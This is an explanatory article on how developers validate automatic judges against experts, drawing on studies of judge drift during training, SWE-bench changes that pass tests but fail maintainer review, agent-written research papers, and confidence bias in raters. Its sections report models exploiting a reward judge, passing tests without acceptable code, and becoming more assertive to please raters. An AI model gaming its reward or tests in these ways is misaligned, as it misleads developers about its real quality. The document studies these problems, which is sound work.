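If a judge is reliable only near the outputs on which experts checked it, a developer can stop training before the model's outputs move too far from those and consult the experts again. Ye and Benton tested this approach on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 in the expert's role, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 in that role. In each task, the judge that supplied the reward was based on the same small model that was being trained.

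In one version of the method, the developer collects about 100 grades from the expert after every 50 training steps. If the expert's scores have clearly dropped, training stops. The expert then grades fresh outputs and explains the grades, and a new rubric for the judge draws on these explanations. In another version, the developer retrains the judge on fresh expert feedback at fixed intervals.

To measure success, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's grades. This took around 100,000 graded outputs and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much of that improvement each method achieved, and how many expert grades it needed by comparison:

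| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge, stopped once the expert's score fell | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with updated rubrics | Up to 35%, with a fiftieth of the grades | About 35%, with a thirtieth of the grades |
| Judge retrained on the expert's feedback | About 80% with as little as a twentieth of the grades, 100% with a third | 100%, with a tenth of the grades |

On research plans, updating the rubric did no better than using the original judge and stopping in time. Retraining the judge worked much better, but only when it learned from the expert's written feedback. In the story task, a judge trained only on the scores became misleading within 200 steps of every update.

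These results support the general approach, but a panel of five people couldn't supply the feedback. The lightest version of retraining began with 3,000 expert grades and added 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes per grade, the first batch alone would take 500 hours. Ye and Benton also estimate that accurately measuring the correlation between judge and expert takes on the order of 1,000 samples. The periodic checks are more realistic, since 100 grades at the same rate take about 17 hours. They would at least show when to stop, which matters because Ye and Benton found the damage hard to reverse.

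A human expert might get tired and grade less consistently than Claude, so the savings could be smaller in practice.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Both the judge and the experts can prefer a trained model to its predecessor when the model is still unfit for the job. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, compares an automatic pass with the standard that people apply in practice. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check whether each fix works.

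METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. Their reviews covered three projects and 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%.

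After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Averaged over five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests' pass rate was 24.2 points above the maintainers' adjusted approval rate. The gap between their yearly rates of improvement is much less certain:

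| Data used | Tests minus maintainers, average level | Tests minus maintainers, improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) | 9.6 points (5.5) |
| All models, not adjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn project only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
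| Sphinx project only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap in level is large in every row, while the gap in improvement varies in size and even in sign. METR considers the second result only weak evidence. Together, the first two rows imply that the pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted approval rate by about 18. Newer models therefore do better by both the tests and the maintainers' judgements, but a developer who relied on the tests alone would overestimate how many changes are ready to use and might also overestimate the progress.

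Two models can also pass tests about equally often but differ in ways the tests don't measure. In METR's sample, the tests passed 61 changes by GPT-5, 60 by Claude Opus 4 and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Claude models'.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the stylistic problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest part of a newer benchmark built around maintainers' criteria. The tasks in that part are deliberately difficult, so the score can't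 be used to judge whether the gap METR measured has grown or shrunk.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI says that developers write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. Epoch AI's page on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark carries the label "Flawed". Wrongful rejections were rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem.

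### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, applied an absolute standard to a task much closer to a research plan. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to produce its own paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions.

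The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed that the agents had surveyed the literature and run hundreds of hours of experiments without help. But they criticised the choice of data, the unclear writing and conclusions that went far beyond the evidence. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

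A pairwise comparison would not show that neither paper was publishable. If two agents had written these papers on the same question, a panel would have preferred one of them, an automatic judge might have agreed, and the developer could have reported directional agreement.

The study also shows why a judge's absolute verdicts are hard to validate when all the work is poor. During the projects, the agents' built-in automatic reviewer never recommended accepting a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it noted many of the faults that the experts later found. But as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. To test whether the reviewer recognises good work, they would also have needed papers good enough to accept.

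The experts' verdict has limits. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Two papers are also far too few to estimate how often agents succeed. Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as reviewers because they had spent months on the exact question and could judge the details better than most conference reviewers. They published the reviews, and the agent's files for one of the two papers, so that other experts can check the verdict.

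A directional check remains just as useful for choosing between two systems, because a developer who must pick one model needs to know which is better, even if both have serious faults. Absolute standards are also less consistent than they sound. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes that had previously been accepted. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review.

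Experts who are already reading both outputs can easily answer one more question, such as whether they would approve the change or act on the memo. If they also rate some human work under the same conditions, as METR's maintainers did, readers can tell whether a low approval rate reflects poor outputs or strict experts.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

An expert who approves a research plan may still be wrong about whether it will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this by having people carry out ideas that experts had already rated. Human researchers wrote 19 of them, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. All the ideas concerned language models or related topics.

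Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers, let them choose topics they knew, and gave each a random idea from those topics. The researchers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the idea. They each spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, and they could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

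The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone ran an experiment, the experts rated the AI's ideas significantly higher on all four criteria. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher on all four. An automatic judge that agreed with the first group of experts would therefore have rated the AI's ideas higher, and the later reviews wouldn't have supported that result.

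There is strong evidence that scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas, but weaker evidence that the human ideas overtook them. If each idea counts once, none of the differences after the experiments is significant. Several become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but that treats four or five reviews of the same project as independent. The safest conclusion is that the AI's lead disappeared.

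Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop, because the reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a 2026 paper that maps the arguments of several studies, summarises Si and colleagues' explanation that reviewers of a finished project see experimental results and apply stricter standards of rigour, while reviewers of an idea often have to speculate. The paper also lists, as an open question, whether a reward model could learn to predict experimental outcomes.

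The result matters for Goel and colleagues' research plans, because their experts also read plans that nobody had carried out. It doesn't prove that the experts chose the wrong model, since the trained model's plans would still be better if both models' plans fell short by the same amount in practice. But training may have made the plans more convincing without making them work better, in which case the trained model's plans would fall short by more. The experts gave some reason for concern by rating the trained model's plans as less feasible.

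The experts' scores for individual ideas were also poor predictors of later results. In most cases, an idea's scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated. For the AI's ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that experts found more exciting on paper tended to score lower on it afterwards.

### When judge and experts share a preference

Experts may overrate a plan for the same reasons an automatic judge does, such as the plan's confident tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied this effect with an earlier generation of language models. They instructed the models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and had separate groups of crowd workers judge how assertive the answers were, how good they were and whether they contained errors.

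Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't prove a bias, since better answers may deserve a more confident tone. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers had missed many factual errors, and more in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

The crowd workers' overall impression of an answer also affected how they rated its specific qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different question. The crowd workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the answers were no less accurate. A panel's separate ratings for soundness, clarity and usefulness may therefore partly reflect a single overall impression.

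These raters were crowd workers, and specialists would probably catch more factual errors. But their training doesn't remove every preference of this kind. When Yang and colleagues made the weaker legal documents longer, practising lawyers chose the better ones much less often.

A small calculation shows how much agreement a shared preference can produce. Suppose that confidence has nothing to do with quality. On 60% of pairs, a rater picks the output that sounds more confident, and on the rest the rater tosses a coin. This rater picks the confident output 80% of the time. If an expert and a judge both choose in this way, they agree on

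0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

or 68% of pairs, yet neither finds the better output more than half the time. If each output is equally likely to be the confident one, their kappa is 0.36, higher than the majority of Goel and colleagues' three model judges reached with the experts. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because both raters respond to the same feature.

The same thing happens at the system level. If system X sounds more confident than system Y on 80% of pairs, both raters give X a win rate of 68%, even if X's outputs are no better than Y's.

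A reward model trained on people's choices can also learn their preference for confidence, and a language model trained to score well on it may then become more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They compared only a few models with different training, so Llama 2's assertiveness could have other causes.

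A team can test for a suspected preference by changing the tone or length of an output while keeping its content. If the experts and the judge both change their choice, their agreement on the original pair is weak evidence of quality. This test works only for features that someone has thought of, and it can't show whether a preference is wrong.

### When expert preference is the best evidence available

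Measuring outcomes would settle some of these doubts, but it takes a lot of time and money. The projects in Si and colleagues' study took about 4,400 hours, and at the published rates the researchers and reviewers cost roughly $120,000, not counting computing. Carrying out all 200 plans that Goel and colleagues' experts read would take 20,600 hours at 103 hours each, over 90 times as long as the experts were allotted for comparing them.

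Outcomes also take time. Si and colleagues gave their participants three months, and a developer who waited that long to choose between two versions of a model might have replaced both by then. The wait can be much longer in medicine or law. A good decision can also turn out badly, as when a sound legal argument loses because of a witness or a well-designed experiment fails by chance. A single outcome is therefore a noisy measure too, and it can take many to show which system gives better advice.

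What counts as a good outcome is often a matter of judgement too. Si and colleagues' final scores came from experts who read the papers, so the study compares expert opinion before the experiments with better-informed expert opinion after them, and doesn't show that outcomes can replace experts. For creative writing or the clarity of a memo, the opinion of informed readers may be what a developer wants to improve, and there is no later result to wait for.

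Where outcomes exist, a team can use a few to check the experts, just as it uses the experts to check the judge. The team would draw some goals at random, carry out both plans for each and see whether the experts had preferred the one that worked better. But even 20 goals would take about 4,100 hours, and one system's plans would have to do better on at least 15 of them for a significant result. Most teams would find it more practical to have experts check the parts of a plan that can fail early, such as whether the data exist, the budget is sufficient and the first experiment runs.
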